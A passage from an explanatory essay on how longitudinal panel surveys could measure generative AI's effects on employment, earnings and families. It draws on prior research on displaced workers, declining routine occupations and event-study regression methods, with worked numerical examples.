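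In the United States, employment of young workers in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI fell by about 19 percent in the states where people use AI most. It fell least in the states where they use it least. This is only suggestive evidence that AI use caused the decline, because states that use more AI also differ in other ways.

The American and Danish results also cover different periods and age groups. The American data run 18 months longer, over a period when the gap was widening. The main Danish earnings result describes people of all ages who had jobs, while the American finding is largely about young people firms did not hire. If AI made it harder to get a first job but did not affect the pay of people already employed, both results would follow.

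### What the sources record about one person over ten years

A hypothetical woman starts work as a customer-support agent in 2022, at 23. She begins using AI in 2024 and loses her job in 2026. She moves to another city, spends two years out of work and retraining, and by 2032 is a dental hygienist earning less than she otherwise would have. The table shows how much of this history each kind of data could contain if she were in the sample.

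| Data | What it would record | What would be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Online surveys of AI use | Her job and whether she used AI, on the day she answered | Everything before and after that day |
| ADP payroll records | Her occupation and base pay each month until 2026 | Her AI use, the reason she left and all later years, unless another sampled firm hired her |
| Current Population Survey | Her job status in eight months out of a 16-month span | The rest of the decade, and anything after she moved |
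| Danish surveys and registers, if she lived in Denmark | Her earnings, hours and occupation every month, including after the layoff | Her AI use after the last survey she answered |

The Danish registers come closest to a full history of a worker's life, and they include wealth, so researchers could eventually see whether she ran down her savings. But the data on AI use come from surveys in only two years. A worker who first tried a chatbot in 2025 would still be recorded as a non-user until researchers asked again.

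## What can a panel detect that repeated cross-sections miss?

Suppose an occupation employs 100 people in 2022 and 80 in 2028. In case A, 20 people leave for better jobs and their employers do not replace them. In case B, some employers lay off 50 people while others hire 30 newcomers of similar age, training and pay. A repeated cross-section cannot distinguish the two cases.

| | Case A | Case B |
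|---|---|---|
| In the occupation in 2022 | 100 | 100 |
| Left by 2028 | 20 | 50 |
| Joined by 2028 | 0 | 30 |
| In the occupation in 2028 | 80 | 80 |

Researchers with a panel can fill in the two middle rows because they have each person's answers for both years. The encyclopedia article *Panel Studies* uses the term "turnover table" for a cross-count of the same people's answers at two dates. In case A the people who left are better off, though 20 younger people may have missed an opening. In case B we would want to know how many of the 50 found work again, how long it took and what their new jobs paid. A national survey in 2028 would probably include some of them, but it would record them as shop assistants, nurses or people without work, with nothing to connect them to their old occupation.

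### Who moved in and out

Economists call the numbers joining and leaving gross flows. They are linked to the net change by simple arithmetic:

employment in 2028 = employment in 2022 + joined − left.

Case A is 100 + 0 − 20, and case B is 100 + 30 − 50.

Job gains and losses are often far larger than the net change. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) tracked jobs at American workplaces from the end of 2022 to early 2026. The typical industry gained 16.2 percent in employment at newly opened workplaces and lost 13.6 percent at existing ones, for a net gain of 2.6 percent. But those figures count jobs, so they don't show whether the people who lost jobs at the old workplaces got the jobs at the new ones.

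Two Federal Reserve economists, Ahn and Carollo (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Reallocation*, followed people from month to month in the CPS. Among workers in the most exposed occupations, about 4 percent of the labor force, unemployment rose by 1.4 percentage points between late 2022 and May 2026. It rose by 0.4 points in the less exposed half of the scale. There are two ways this could have happened, because the unemployment rate depends on two flows:

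unemployment rate ≈ *s* / (*s* + *f*),

where *s* is the share of employed people who become unemployed each month and *f* is the share of unemployed people who find work. Since 2012, *s* has averaged 0.8 percent in the most exposed group and *f* has averaged 24.4 percent, which gives a rate of about 3.2 percent. If *f* falls to 18 percent, the rate rises to 4.3 percent. It also rises to 4.3 percent if *f* stays the same and *s* goes up to 1.1 percent. In the first case people who are already out of work wait longer for a job, and in the second more people lose one. Ahn and Carollo found that most of the rise came from slower job-finding.

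Employers' totals of hires and departures are less detailed than panel data. Suppose a call center with 100 staff hires ten people in a quarter, four of whom quit within weeks, and also loses eight of its original staff. Counting everyone gives 10 hires and 12 departures, while leaving out the four who came and went gives 6 hires and 8 departures. Staff numbers fall by two either way. Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, compared the two methods using government data on industries and found that the choice changes how much of young workers' relative decline in exposed industries appears to come from hiring and how much from departures. They also concluded that such totals cannot show whether the problem is getting a first job or something that happens to young people who already have one. A panel with full job histories could show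 which it is.

A panel could also show where people went. *AI-Accelerated Occupational Decline and the Mobility Trap* used CPS data on individual moves and found that workers in declining occupations with high AI exposure were 5.2 times more likely to move into another declining occupation than into a growing one. Workers who make that move may soon have to move again, and a survey that follows people for only 16 months will usually miss the second move.

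Panels can also show occupation changes that never happened. Suppose none of 1,000 workers changes occupation between two waves, but staff randomly assign 3 percent of them to the wrong occupation each time. About 30 workers will be misclassified in the first wave and another 30 in the second, so the panel will show about 60 changes. Most of these errors would cancel out in a comparison of two cross-sections.

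### Keeping displaced workers in the count

Most studies of exposed workers classify people by their current job, which can make a harmful change look like a good one. For example, 100 support agents might earn an average of $50,000 in 2022, with half earning $40,000 and half earning $60,000. By 2028, employers have laid off 20 of the lower-paid agents, who now work in shops for $30,000, and nobody else's pay has changed. Repeated cross-sections would show support agents' average pay rising to $52,500, while a panel following the original 100 people would show their average pay falling to $48,000.

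- Agents in 2028: (30 × $40,000 + 50 × $60,000) / 80 = $52,500, a rise of 5 percent.
- People who were agents in 2022: (30 × $40,000 + 50 × $60,000 + 20 × $30,000) / 100 = $48,000, a fall of 4 percent.

The second calculation assigns people to the occupation they held before AI arrived, whatever they do later, so it requires data on the same people at both dates.

Changes in who holds a job make existing results harder to interpret. *The Wage Effects of Generative AI* (Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín, 2026) compared occupations near the top and bottom of the exposure scale and found that pay in the more exposed ones had fallen by 4.9 percent relative to the others, and starting pay by about 11 percent, with no detectable change in employment. Employers may be paying similar people less, or they may be hiring people who would have earned less anyway. To judge which matters more, we would need to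 know what the new hires earned before.

People who stop looking for work are even harder to track. The Economic Innovation Group, a Washington think tank, found that unemployment rose by only 0.30 percentage points among the most exposed fifth of workers between 2022 and early 2025, compared with 0.94 points among the least exposed fifth (EIG 2025). It suggested that workers displaced by AI might be leaving the labor force, and so not being counted as unemployed. Ahn and Carollo could find a current or previous occupation for about nine in ten unemployed people, and they filled many of the gaps from the same person's other interviews. They left people outside the labor force out of their main analysis because the information on them was too patchy.

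A rotating panel can follow the same people for a year. In *Are the Careers of Older Workers Being Cut Short by AI?*, Sanzenbacher (2026) took CPS respondents aged 55 and over, recorded their occupation at the fourth interview and checked whether they were still working at the eighth. Before ChatGPT, older people in exposed occupations were less likely than others to stop working, but most of that difference has since disappeared. He estimates that an older computer programmer's chance of stopping work within a year has risen from 8.7 to 11.1 percent, while a painter's has barely changed. Sanzenbacher warns that something else, such as cuts in government research spending, may have hit the same occupations. The data also end after a year, so a programmer who takes 18 months to find another job looks the same as one who never works again.

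The starting date has to come before AI could have affected anyone's job. The last PSID wave before ChatGPT's release was in 2021, which is not ideal. *Effects of Long‐Term Exposure to the Earned Income Tax Credit*, a study of a federal tax refund for low-paid workers, left that wave out of its main analysis because the pandemic and a new web questionnaire produced unusual answers. Researchers studying AI should probably check each person's 2021 occupation against the one recorded in 2019.

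Young people who started work after 2022, for whom the American evidence of harm is strongest, have no earlier occupation. Their exposure to AI has to be measured another way, such as by what they studied. Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026), in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, did this using millions of university syllabi. They found that graduates whose courses covered more AI-exposed material found their first jobs faster and earned more in them after ChatGPT came out.

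### Comparing people with their earlier selves

A graphic designer who uses AI might earn $70,000 in 2026, while a colleague who doesn't use it earns $60,000. A cross-section from 2026 would show only the $10,000 gap. A panel would also show that they earned $64,000 and $54,000 in 2022, when neither used AI. Both got the same $6,000 raise, so the data give no sign that AI affected their pay. Any lasting difference between the two, such as talent or schooling, already affected their pay in 2022, so subtracting the earlier figure removes it. The same subtraction eliminated the 9 percent pay advantage of Danish AI users whose employers encouraged them to use it.

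Subtraction doesn't remove differences that were already growing. If the first designer had been getting larger raises than the second since 2015, researchers comparing only 2022 and 2026 would attribute the wider pay gap to AI, even though it would have widened anyway. A long panel includes the earlier years, so researchers can check for such a trend before they choose whom to compare.

Following the same people also makes estimates of change more precise. Suppose pay has a standard deviation σ of $30,000, a researcher interviews *n* = 1,000 people in each of two years, and the correlation ρ between a person's pay in the two years is 0.8. The standard error of the change in average pay, a measure of how far chance could throw it off, is

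- with the same people both times: σ√(2(1 − ρ)/*n*) = $600;
- with new people the second time: σ√(2/*n*) = about $1,340.

To match the panel, the researcher would need five times as many people in each cross-section.

A panel also records the order of events, which Lemay (*Understanding the Mechanism of Panel Attrition*, 2009) regards as one of the design's main strengths. If researchers asked panel members about AI use at every wave, they could often tell whether people like the Danish users who changed occupation started using AI before or after the change.

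### Setbacks and lasting losses

Suppose a study follows 100 people who held exposed jobs in 2022, and ten of them are out of work in each of the 2025, 2027 and 2029 waves. They might be the same ten people every time, with at least four years of lost income and skills that are going out of date. Or they might be 30 different people, each between jobs when interviewed. Repeated cross-sections would show 10 percent out of work each time in either case, but a panel would distinguish the two. The difference matters for policy, since a few months of benefits may be enough for the 30 but would do little for the ten.

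A yearly poverty rate doesn't show how many people are ever poor. Finding that out requires following people for much of their lives, as *The Likelihood of Experiencing Relative Poverty over the Life Course* does with the PSID. The tax-credit study takes people born between 1933 and 1969, measures their exposure to the credit earlier in life, and looks at whether a disability limited their work at ages 50 to 61. An equivalent study of AI could examine in 2050 how people who lost their jobs in their thirties were faring in their fifties, but only if somebody had interviewed them in the 2020s. Older panels have data on many past layoffs, which give some idea of what to expect.

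### Age, period and birth cohort

The fall in employment among exposed workers aged 22 to 25 could be an age, period or cohort effect. If employers now have less use for beginners, it is an age effect, and each new group of young people will face the same difficulty, though today's group may grow out of it. If hiring is weak everywhere, for example because of high interest rates, it is a period effect and may pass. If people born around 2002 are worse prepared because the pandemic disrupted their schooling, it is a cohort effect and will persist as they get older.

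The payroll data in Brynjolfsson and colleagues follow an age band, and anyone who was 23 or older in November 2022 had left it by June 2026. The researchers checked that young people were not leaving the band, or moving between more and less exposed occupations, at a noticeably different rate than before. That rules out one source of error, but the headcounts for the two dates still cover almost entirely different people. In millions of LinkedIn profiles, Frank and colleagues found that people who graduated from 2021 onward were less likely than earlier graduates to enter exposed jobs. The gap opened before late 2022, which suggests a cause older than ChatGPT.

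Even a perfect panel cannot fully separate the effects of age, calendar year and birth year, because any two of them determine the third. Suppose pay rises by $1,000 with each year of age and nothing else matters. We would see the same pay if age made no difference, pay rose by $1,000 every calendar year, and each birth cohort earned $1,000 less than the one born a year earlier. To choose between these explanations, researchers have to assume something, such as that birth year has no effect of its own.

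Panels can detect sudden breaks. If pay rises steadily for years and then drops at every age in 2026, something happened that year. Comparing workers who are more and less exposed to AI also helps, provided that age and birth year would otherwise have affected both groups alike.

A panel adds less to the study of birth cohorts than it does elsewhere, because birth years don't change and a repeated cross-section can also follow a cohort. But only the panel follows the same individuals over time. If the average pay of people who were 24 in 2026 has caught up by 2036, a panel could show whether those who had failed to get into software got in later or whether the average rose because better-paid immigrants of the same age had arrived.

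### The rest of the family

Kevin, the grandson in the earlier example of the Miller family, turns 40 in 2026. Suppose he has kept answering the PSID, and that he loses a $50,000 job processing insurance claims and takes another at $30,000. His wife moves from part-time to full-time work and earns $8,000 more. His mother, Carol, sends them $4,000 a year. The family's income has fallen by

$20,000 − $8,000 − $4,000 = $8,000,

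which is much less than Kevin's own loss. But his wife is working longer hours, and Carol has $4,000 less to live on each year.

Kevin and Carol are both sample persons, so the PSID interviews both households and could have information on both the giver and the receiver. If the money had come from Kevin's wife's parents, who are not in the study, the PSID would cover only the receiver. The CPS records the jobs of everyone at an address, so it might catch his wife's move to full-time work if it happened between two interviews. It would not show how the change affected Carol, who lives elsewhere.

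Effects on children take the longest to appear. In 1997 the PSID began a separate study of 3,563 children aged 12 or under, the Child Development Supplement, and interviewed many of them again about five and ten years later, according to *Trajectories of poverty and economic hardship among American families*. Researchers can link children's records to their parents' work. *Work, race and breastfeeding outcomes for mothers in the United States* matched children's health information from a 2014 round to their mothers' jobs in the 2007 to 2015 waves. A similar study could compare the schooling of children whose parents lost work to AI with that of other children, but the sample of affected children would be small. If 5 percent of 3,500 children had such a parent, researchers would have 175 cases before dividing them by age or income.

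### How much of this is available more cheaply?

*Linking public issues with private troubles*, a paper on panel studies in developing countries, acknowledges that panels are complex and costly. Critics can reasonably ask whether something simpler would do. *Collecting Panel Data in Developing Countries*, a review of the case for panels, found only "real, if modest, benefits" in adding some panel element to household surveys.

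The simplest alternative is to ask people about the past. An interviewer in 2028 could ask everyone what job they had in November 2022 and why they left it. Those two questions would separate case A from case B without losing anyone to attrition. Most people can name an occupation from six years ago. They are less likely to accurately recall what it paid or how many weeks they spent looking for the next one, and those details show how large the loss was.

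The usefulness of such questions also depends on who is asked. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Improving Federal Survey Data Collection on AI's Workforce Impacts* (2026) proposes a yearly CPS supplement on AI. One question would ask whether AI had changed the number of people in the respondent's immediate team in the last six months. Only people who use AI in their job would be asked this, so the supplement would miss a colleague who had lost her job. Respondents would also give the same answer, "decreased", whether their team had lost five people and hired three or two people had left for better jobs.

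Short rotating panels such as the CPS detect more than repeated cross-sections do. The CPS is better than the PSID for studying movements within a year, and most of what we know about gross flows under AI comes from it. Its samples are several times larger than the PSID's, and the CPS studies of job-finding and of older workers both came out within months of the data. But the Foundation for American Innovation cautions that the CPS sample is too small for reliable results on many subgroups and occupations. It favors adding occupation to the wage records that nearly all American employers already send to state unemployment insurance agencies.

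With synthetic cohorts, researchers can cover decades without interviewing anybody twice. They treat the average for a birth group as if it were one person followed over time. Verbeek (2007) explains in *Pseudo panels and repeated cross-sections* that this removes fixed differences between groups, much as a panel removes fixed differences between people. Repeated cross-sections are also much less affected by attrition and often have many more respondents.

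The groups have to rest on traits that do not change and that researchers know for everyone, such as year of birth or sex. Occupation doesn't qualify, since a person interviewed only in 2028 reports the job held in 2028. This matters a great deal for AI. Suppose the 100 workers in case B belong to a birth group of 5,000 people, and the 50 who lost their jobs each earn $20,000 less as a result. The group's average pay falls by

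50 × $20,000 / 5,000 = $200.

If pay varies as before, the standard error of a change in the average is about $950 even when the survey reaches 2,000 members of the group each time, so the loss would be too small to detect. Many well-known studies have used groups of a few hundred people, which makes the error larger. Synthetic cohorts would work better for an effect on most of a birth group, such as a general shortage of first jobs.

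Fresh samples are better for measuring current levels. If we used the earlier survey of 1,000 people in each of two years to estimate average pay over both years rather than the change, the standard error would be about $670 with new people each year and $900 with the same people, because a person's second interview repeats much of what we learned from the first. A fresh sample can also include people who recently arrived in the country, and it can detect a rapid change in AI use long before the next wave of the PSID.

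## What have long panels shown about earlier job losses and declining occupations?

Economists have followed workers through factory closures, recessions and the spread of office computers, in some cases for nearly 40 years. People who lost their jobs usually lost more income, and for longer, than a single survey would have shown. People whose occupation slowly shrank lost less income on average than might be expected from the drop in its number of workers, though the lowest-paid among them did badly.

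### Workers who lost their jobs

Western Pennsylvania had double-digit unemployment for much of the 1980s. In *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers*, Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan (1992) used government records on 5 percent of the state's workers to track quarterly earnings from 1974 to 1986. They compared 9,568 people who left their firm between 1980 and 1986 with 14,028 who stayed, all of whom had worked for the same firm since at least 1974. Their main results cover people who left firms that had shrunk by more than 30 percent, because few of them would have left by choice.

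Six years after leaving, these workers earned $1,500 a quarter less than expected (in 1987 dollars), a loss of 25 percent of their earlier pay. Their earnings recovered very little after the third year. Their earnings had begun to fall about three years before they left, partly because firms were temporarily laying them off more often.

Because earnings start falling before a layoff, a study that compares later pay only with pay in the year before it can understate the loss. Suppose a machinist would normally have earned $6,000 a quarter, but his pay averages $5,300 in the year before his employer lays him off and $4,500 six years later. He has lost $1,500 a quarter, but a researcher who knew only his pay in the year before the layoff would calculate $800. Jacobson and colleagues estimate that their figure would have been nearly 50 percent smaller if they had used only one year of prior earnings.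 They think studies based on the Displaced Workers Survey, which asks people about jobs they have lost, probably understated the losses for this reason. They also cite Ruhm (1991), who had found the same decline before job loss in the PSID.

The Pennsylvania sample included only people with some earnings in the state every calendar year. This excluded people who had retired or moved away, and anyone who spent a full calendar year out of work, whose losses were probably the largest.

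In *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers Revisited*, Couch and Placzek (2010) found smaller losses after mass layoffs in Connecticut than earlier research had found in Pennsylvania. Displaced workers' earnings fell by more than 30 percent at first and were still down by up to 15 percent after six years. Couch and Placzek attribute the difference between the states to the unusually high share of Pennsylvania's displaced workers who claimed unemployment benefits.

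Ann Stevens used the PSID to study what happened after the first job loss. In *Long-Term Effects of Job Displacement*, a working paper that became a journal article in 1997, she found that earnings fell by 25 percent in the year after a plant closing or layoff, and were still about 9 percent down six or more years later. Much of the lasting loss came from people who lost another job in the meantime. Those who avoided a second loss were only 1 percent down. If half the workers had lost another job, for example, that half would have to be about 17 percent down to produce the average:

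0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 17 = 9 percent.

A researcher who surveyed these workers only once, six years later, might find the 9 percent loss by asking about past pay, but would see its cause only if they also listed every later layoff. The workers who lost jobs repeatedly did not belong to any easily identified group, so it would have been hard to pick them out for help in advance.

Stevens's finding raises a question about the way most researchers measure losses, which is to compare displaced workers with people who never lost a job during the study. Krolikowski (2017), in *Choosing a Control Group for Displaced Workers*, argues that this attributes all later instability to the first layoff, because the comparison group leaves out people who kept their jobs at first and lost them later. Suppose ten workers keep their jobs in 2026, but three of them lose their jobs in 2028. In 2032 those three earn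 $40,000 each and the other seven earn $60,000 each, while a worker who lost her job in 2026 earns $50,000. Her estimated loss is $10,000 if she is compared with only the seven, but $4,000 if she is compared with the average of all ten.

- Compared with the seven: 1 − 50/60 = 17 percent lost.
- Compared with all ten, who average $54,000: 1 − 50/54 = 7 percent lost.

When Krolikowski changed the comparison group in an analysis of PSID data, the estimated long-run earnings loss from losing a job fell from 25 percent to as little as 5 percent. Both estimates are legitimate. The larger one compares losing a job with having a secure one, and the smaller one compares losing it now with facing the ordinary risk of losing it later. The two could be very far apart if AI makes a whole occupation less secure.

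### Workers whose occupations shrank

The share of Americans in routine jobs, such as clerical and factory work, fell steadily from the late 1980s, and many economists attributed the decline to computers and other machines. Nearly all the evidence came from repeated cross-sections, and a common assumption was that most of the displaced workers had moved into low-paid service jobs.

Cortes (2012), in *Where Have the Routine Workers Gone?*, tested this by following men in the PSID from 1976 to 2007. After 1990, about 13 percent of those in routine jobs had moved into professional, technical or managerial work two years later, and only 3 percent had moved into service work. The better-paid tended to move up, and the lowest-paid were the most likely to go into services. The table compares the pay growth of men who moved with that of men who stayed in routine jobs.

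| Move out of routine work | Over two years | Over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| To professional, technical or managerial jobs | 6 to 12 percent faster | 14 to 16 percent faster |
| To service jobs | about 14 percent slower | 5 to 12 percent faster |

A two-year study would have shown only a loss from moving into services. Over ten years, the men who moved came out ahead of those who stayed in routine jobs, whose wages were falling behind everyone else's. But Cortes studied only men's wages, so his comparisons leave out women and men who had stopped working. In *Disappearing Routine Jobs*, Cortes, Jaimovich and Siu found that the groups who account for much of the decline in routine work also account for a substantial part of the rise in people without jobs.

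*Where Have the Routine Workers Gone?* assumes that technology lowered the pay of everyone in routine jobs by the same proportion. Danieli (2026), in *Skill-Replacing Technology and Bottom-Half Inequality*, also used PSID data, from 1980 to 2017, but let the value of a worker's skill change over time in each type of occupation. The value of skill in routine jobs fell for more than two decades. Cashiers, for instance, no longer needed arithmetic, so being good at it no longer raised their pay. Skilled people left routine jobs and less skilled people joined.

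Averages hide this kind of loss. If a skilled clerk's hourly pay falls from $25 to $20 while an unskilled clerk's rises from $15 to $18, average pay drops only from $20 to $19. A repeated cross-section would show a fall of 5 percent, although the skilled clerk has lost 20 percent.

*Individual Consequences of Occupational Decline* (Edin, Evans and colleagues, 2022) uses registers of the whole Swedish population to follow earnings over most of a career. It compares people whose 1985 occupation later declined with people of similar age, sex, education, income and location whose occupation did not. It classes an occupation as declining if, according to American handbooks, it had lost at least a quarter of its US jobs since the mid-1980s. In Sweden, employment in these occupations ended up roughly 18 to 33 percent lower relative to the others.

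Workers who started out in declining occupations lost about 5 percent of their total earnings from 1986 to 2013, or 1.4 years' pay over 28 years. The loss was only about 2 percent when the researchers compared people in similar occupations and industries. Someone looking only at headcounts for 1985 and 2013 could easily have expected much larger losses, but many workers had moved to other occupations, and employers could often reduce staff by hiring less and letting people retire.

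The lowest-paid third in each occupation lost 8 to 11 percent of their cumulative earnings, equal to two or three years' pay. Edin and colleagues suggest that these workers found it harder to switch occupations. Unemployment accounts for about a third of the working time lost by people in declining occupations.

This seems to conflict with Danieli, whose results imply that the best-paid routine workers lost most. But Danieli measured how much skill raised pay within routine jobs, while the Swedish study added up all of workers' earnings, including those after they left. Cortes found that the best-paid routine workers were also the most likely to move into professional jobs, so many of them could avoid the pay cut.

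The Swedish losses may be small partly because the country has strong unions and spends heavily on retraining. Edin and colleagues found similarly modest losses in the United States, though with noisier data.

French data offer another explanation for the small losses. *The Anatomy of Polarization* (Cerina, Dienesch and colleagues, 2026) tracked about 1.9 million workers aged 25 to 64 from 1984 to 2021. Moves from routine to professional and managerial jobs reduced routine work's share of employment by about half a percentage point a year throughout the period. Until 1993, people entering routine jobs from outside employment offset about half of that loss, and people moving up from manual jobs also helped keep the share flat. After that, far fewer people entered routine jobs, especially clerical and administrative ones, and the share began to fall.

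So most people in routine jobs did not move to lower-ranked ones. The adjustment fell mainly on people who might once have entered routine jobs. Earlier research using the CPS had reached the same conclusion for the United States. Researchers who knew only each occupation's yearly share of employment could not have distinguished this pattern from widespread demotions.

### Starting out in a bad year

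If newcomers bear most of the adjustment, it matters whether a bad start does lasting harm. Kahn (2010), in *The long-term labor market consequences of graduating from college in a bad economy*, used the National Longitudinal Survey of Youth to study white men who left college between 1979 and 1989, a period that included a deep recession. She compared those who graduated when unemployment was high with those who graduated when it was low. Some students stay in college to wait out a recession, so she also used year of birth, which nobody chooses, to predict the unemployment rate each man would face.

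Each extra percentage point of national unemployment at graduation was associated with 6 to 7 percent lower starting pay, according to the White House's *Birth date, business cycles, and lifetime income*. The gap was still 2.5 percent after 15 years, according to Yale Alumni Magazine's *When the bad times roll*. Those who graduated when unemployment was higher were as likely to be working as anyone else, so a survey that only counted jobs would have missed the pay gap. They worked in lower-level occupations and stayed with their employers slightly longer.

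Kahn studied a small sample of just over 500 men, and later researchers disagree about how long the damage lasts. *A Lost Generation?* linked a federal survey to Social Security earnings records for people who graduated between 1979 and 1994, and found that men's losses shrank by about half within ten years. Altonji, Kahn and Speer (2014) studied the classes of 1974 to 2011 in *Cashier or Consultant?* and found that a large recession cut first-year earnings by roughly 10 percent, and that most of the effects faded over seven years. But people who graduated during the Great Recession, which began in late 2007, lost much more at the start than past patterns implied.

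Schwandt and von Wachter found lasting losses among people who entered work in recessions, using large repeated cross-sections from 1976 to 2015. A panel is not strictly necessary for this question, because the year someone starts work never changes.

### The children of people who lost jobs

Oreopoulos, Page and Stevens (2008), in *The Intergenerational Effects of Worker Displacement*, followed more than 39,000 Canadian fathers and sons through administrative records from 1978 to 1999. Sons whose fathers had lost a job when a firm closed later earned about 9 percent less than similar sons whose fathers had not. They were also more likely to receive unemployment insurance and social assistance. The effect occurred mainly in families that were poor before the job loss.

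Hilger (2016), in *Parental Job Loss and Children's Long-Term Outcomes*, used American records on 7 million fathers' layoffs and found much smaller effects than the Canadian study. He compared children by their age when the father lost his job, from 12 to 29. A layoff when a child is 25 cannot affect whether she went to college at 18, so families hit later serve as a comparison group for those hit earlier. The layoffs cut family income sharply but only slightly reduced college attendance and early earnings. Hilger's result may better describe an average American family, and the Canadian result a poor family, but the two studies differ in too many ways to be sure.

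The PSID has far fewer families but records more about each one. Hegarty (2025), in *Parental Experience and Occupation Risk*, matched about 4,600 parents and children and found that children who were under 16 when a parent lost a job tended to choose occupations with more predictable lifetime earnings, which also paid less on average. She estimates that this choice explains up to 13 percent of the gap between their earnings and those of other children. The results depend on which family characteristics she controls for, and the link may have other causes. With a one-time survey, researchers would have to rely on adults' memories of their parents' careers to find such a link.

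### How closely does AI resemble these shocks?

Swedish workers lost relatively little when their occupations declined slowly, so the speed of decline matters. An occupation that loses a quarter of its jobs over 30 years shrinks by about 1 percent a year. If careers last 40 years, about 2.5 percent of workers retire each year, so employers can make cuts that slowly without dismissing anyone. Losing the same share of jobs in five years would mean shrinking by 5.6 percent a year, and retirements would cover less than half of that.

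AI use at work in Denmark more than doubled in just over two years, but use can grow much faster than jobs disappear. In the American payroll data, firms have so far cut hiring of young people in exposed occupations but have not dismissed more of them. That looks more like French clerical work after 1994 than the Pennsylvania layoffs of the 1980s. If mass layoffs begin, the estimates for displaced workers would be the better guide.

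Routine jobs were concentrated in the lower half of the pay scale, and many of the men who left them moved up into professional and managerial work. Much of that work is now highly exposed to AI, so a junior analyst in 2027 may find that AI has also changed the jobs above hers. However, more of today's exposed workers have degrees, and in France, graduates in routine jobs moved up at about three times the rate of non-graduates of similar age and experience.

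Much therefore depends on whether less affected occupations are hiring, and how well they pay. In Pennsylvania, displaced factory workers who found another manufacturing job were earning about 20 percent less than expected six years later, while those who had to leave manufacturing were earning 38 percent less. Changing industries within manufacturing made almost no difference. If AI affects accounting, programming and customer support at once, many people may have to leave their sector, as the Pennsylvania workers with the larger losses did. The CPS evidence is an early sign of this, since workers leaving declining, exposed occupations often enter other declining ones.

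The recession studies probably understate the harm to new graduates if AI permanently reduces the number of entry-level jobs, because Kahn's graduates could look for better jobs once employers started hiring again. In French clerical and administrative work, the net inflow from non-employment averaged close to zero from 1994 to 2021, and low-skilled manual jobs took in a disproportionate share of the people entering work.

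## How would AI's effect on jobs, earnings and wealth be estimated in a panel?

Researchers with a long enough panel would probably start with an event study, a regression that estimates the gap between workers more and less exposed to AI in each year before and after it arrived. The PSID collects most of the data this requires, but its interviews are awkwardly timed around the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, and it moved most families from telephone to web interviews at about the same time.

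### The regression, term by term

For person *i* in year *t*, the equation is

yᵢₜ = αᵢ + λₜ + Σₖ βₖ (Eᵢ × Dₖₜ) + γXᵢₜ + εᵢₜ

- yᵢₜ is the outcome, such as the person's earnings that year, or 1 if they have a job and 0 if not.
- αᵢ is the person effect, a separate constant for each person. It absorbs everything about them that never changes, such as where they grew up.
- λₜ is the year effect, a constant that is the same for everybody in a given year. It absorbs inflation and general booms and slumps.
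- Eᵢ is the AI exposure score of the occupation the person held before November 2022. It stays the same even if they later change occupation or stop working.
- Dₖₜ is a year indicator, equal to 1 when *t* is year *k* and 0 otherwise. The sum leaves out one year, the base year, and compares every other year with it.
- βₖ is the result. It shows how much more the outcome changed between the base year and year *k* for someone in a fully exposed occupation (a score of 1) than for someone in an occupation with a score of 0.
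- Xᵢₜ stands for the control variables, with γ as their coefficients.
- εᵢₜ is the error, meaning everything else that affected the person that year, such as an illness.

Suppose a panel has only two kinds of worker, with exposure scores of 0.2 and 0.7, and the base year is 2022. These average earnings are invented.

| Year | Score 0.2 | Score 0.7 | Gap | Change in gap since 2022 | βₖ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
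| 2018 | $36,000 | $56,000 | $20,000 | $0 | $0 |
| 2022 | $40,000 | $60,000 | $20,000 | base year | base year |
| 2024 | $43,000 | $61,500 | $18,500 | −$1,500 | −$3,000 |
| 2026 | $46,000 | $63,000 | $17,000 | −$3,000 | −$6,000 |

The last column is the change in the gap divided by the difference in scores. For 2026 that is −$3,000 / (0.7 − 0.2) = −$6,000. If AI's effect is proportional to the score, the more exposed workers lost 0.7 × $6,000 = $4,200 a year and the less exposed lost $1,200. The year effect would absorb any effect that was the same for everyone, so βₖ would not include it.

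### What must hold for βₖ to be an effect of AI

The estimate is valid only if, without AI, earnings in more and less exposed occupations would have changed in parallel after 2022. Nobody can observe that, but the coefficients for earlier years give a partial check. In the table the 2018 coefficient is zero, so the earnings gap between the two groups was steady before 2022.

But that is only true in dollars. From 2018 to 2022 the less exposed workers' pay rose by 11 percent and the more exposed workers' by 7 percent, so in percentage terms the exposed group was already falling behind. Economists usually study earnings in logarithms, which turn equal percentage changes into equal steps. But zero has no logarithm, so this drops anyone who earned nothing all year, including people who lost their jobs and found no other. It is probably best to estimate the effect in both dollars and logarithms,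 and to study employment separately.

Many things besides AI could have widened the gap after 2022, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues checked several of them in their payroll data. The decline among young workers remained when they left out technology firms and computer occupations, and when they accounted for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates and how much of its work people can do from home. They also ran a regression with a separate effect for every firm in every month, which cancels out a firm-wide hiring freeze. In data up to July 2025, they found a 13 percent relative decline with this regression, close to the 15 percent from simple headcounts.

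The decline was also concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them rather than as an aid. High interest rates would not obviously produce that difference. The lack of a similar gap among older workers is weaker evidence, since firms often cut entry-level hiring first in downturns.

A panel study would need similar controls, including education. A person's schooling rarely changes in adulthood, so the person effect already absorbs it. To allow for a worsening market for graduates, researchers have to multiply education by the year indicators, as they do with exposure. They should also avoid controlling for anything AI could have changed. If a laid-off programmer now works in a shop, a regression that controls for current occupation compares her with other shop workers and hides most of her loss.

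The people who stay in the panel must also have fared like those who dropped out. And AI must not have affected the less exposed group, since the regression measures only a difference:

βₖ = effect on fully exposed workers − effect on unexposed workers.

When displaced workers hold down pay in other jobs, as with the support agents in the first section, the loss looks too small. It can also look too large. Suppose AI costs fully exposed workers $6,000 a year but raises electricians' pay by $1,000 because data centers need wiring. A regression with electricians as the comparison group would show a loss of $7,000. More years of interviews don't solve either problem. Researchers could compare cities where different shares of workers are exposed, though people moving between cities can bias that comparison too.

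### Why not simply compare users with non-users?

If a panel collected data on AI use, researchers could replace the exposure score with an indicator for whether each person uses AI. The Danish study did this and found no average effect on earnings. The main difficulty is that people and their employers choose who uses AI. Humlum and Vestergaard found that about 40 percent of workers had used AI chatbots on the job even where the employer did nothing to promote them, compared with 93 percent where the employer encouraged their use, supplied its own chatbot and offered training.

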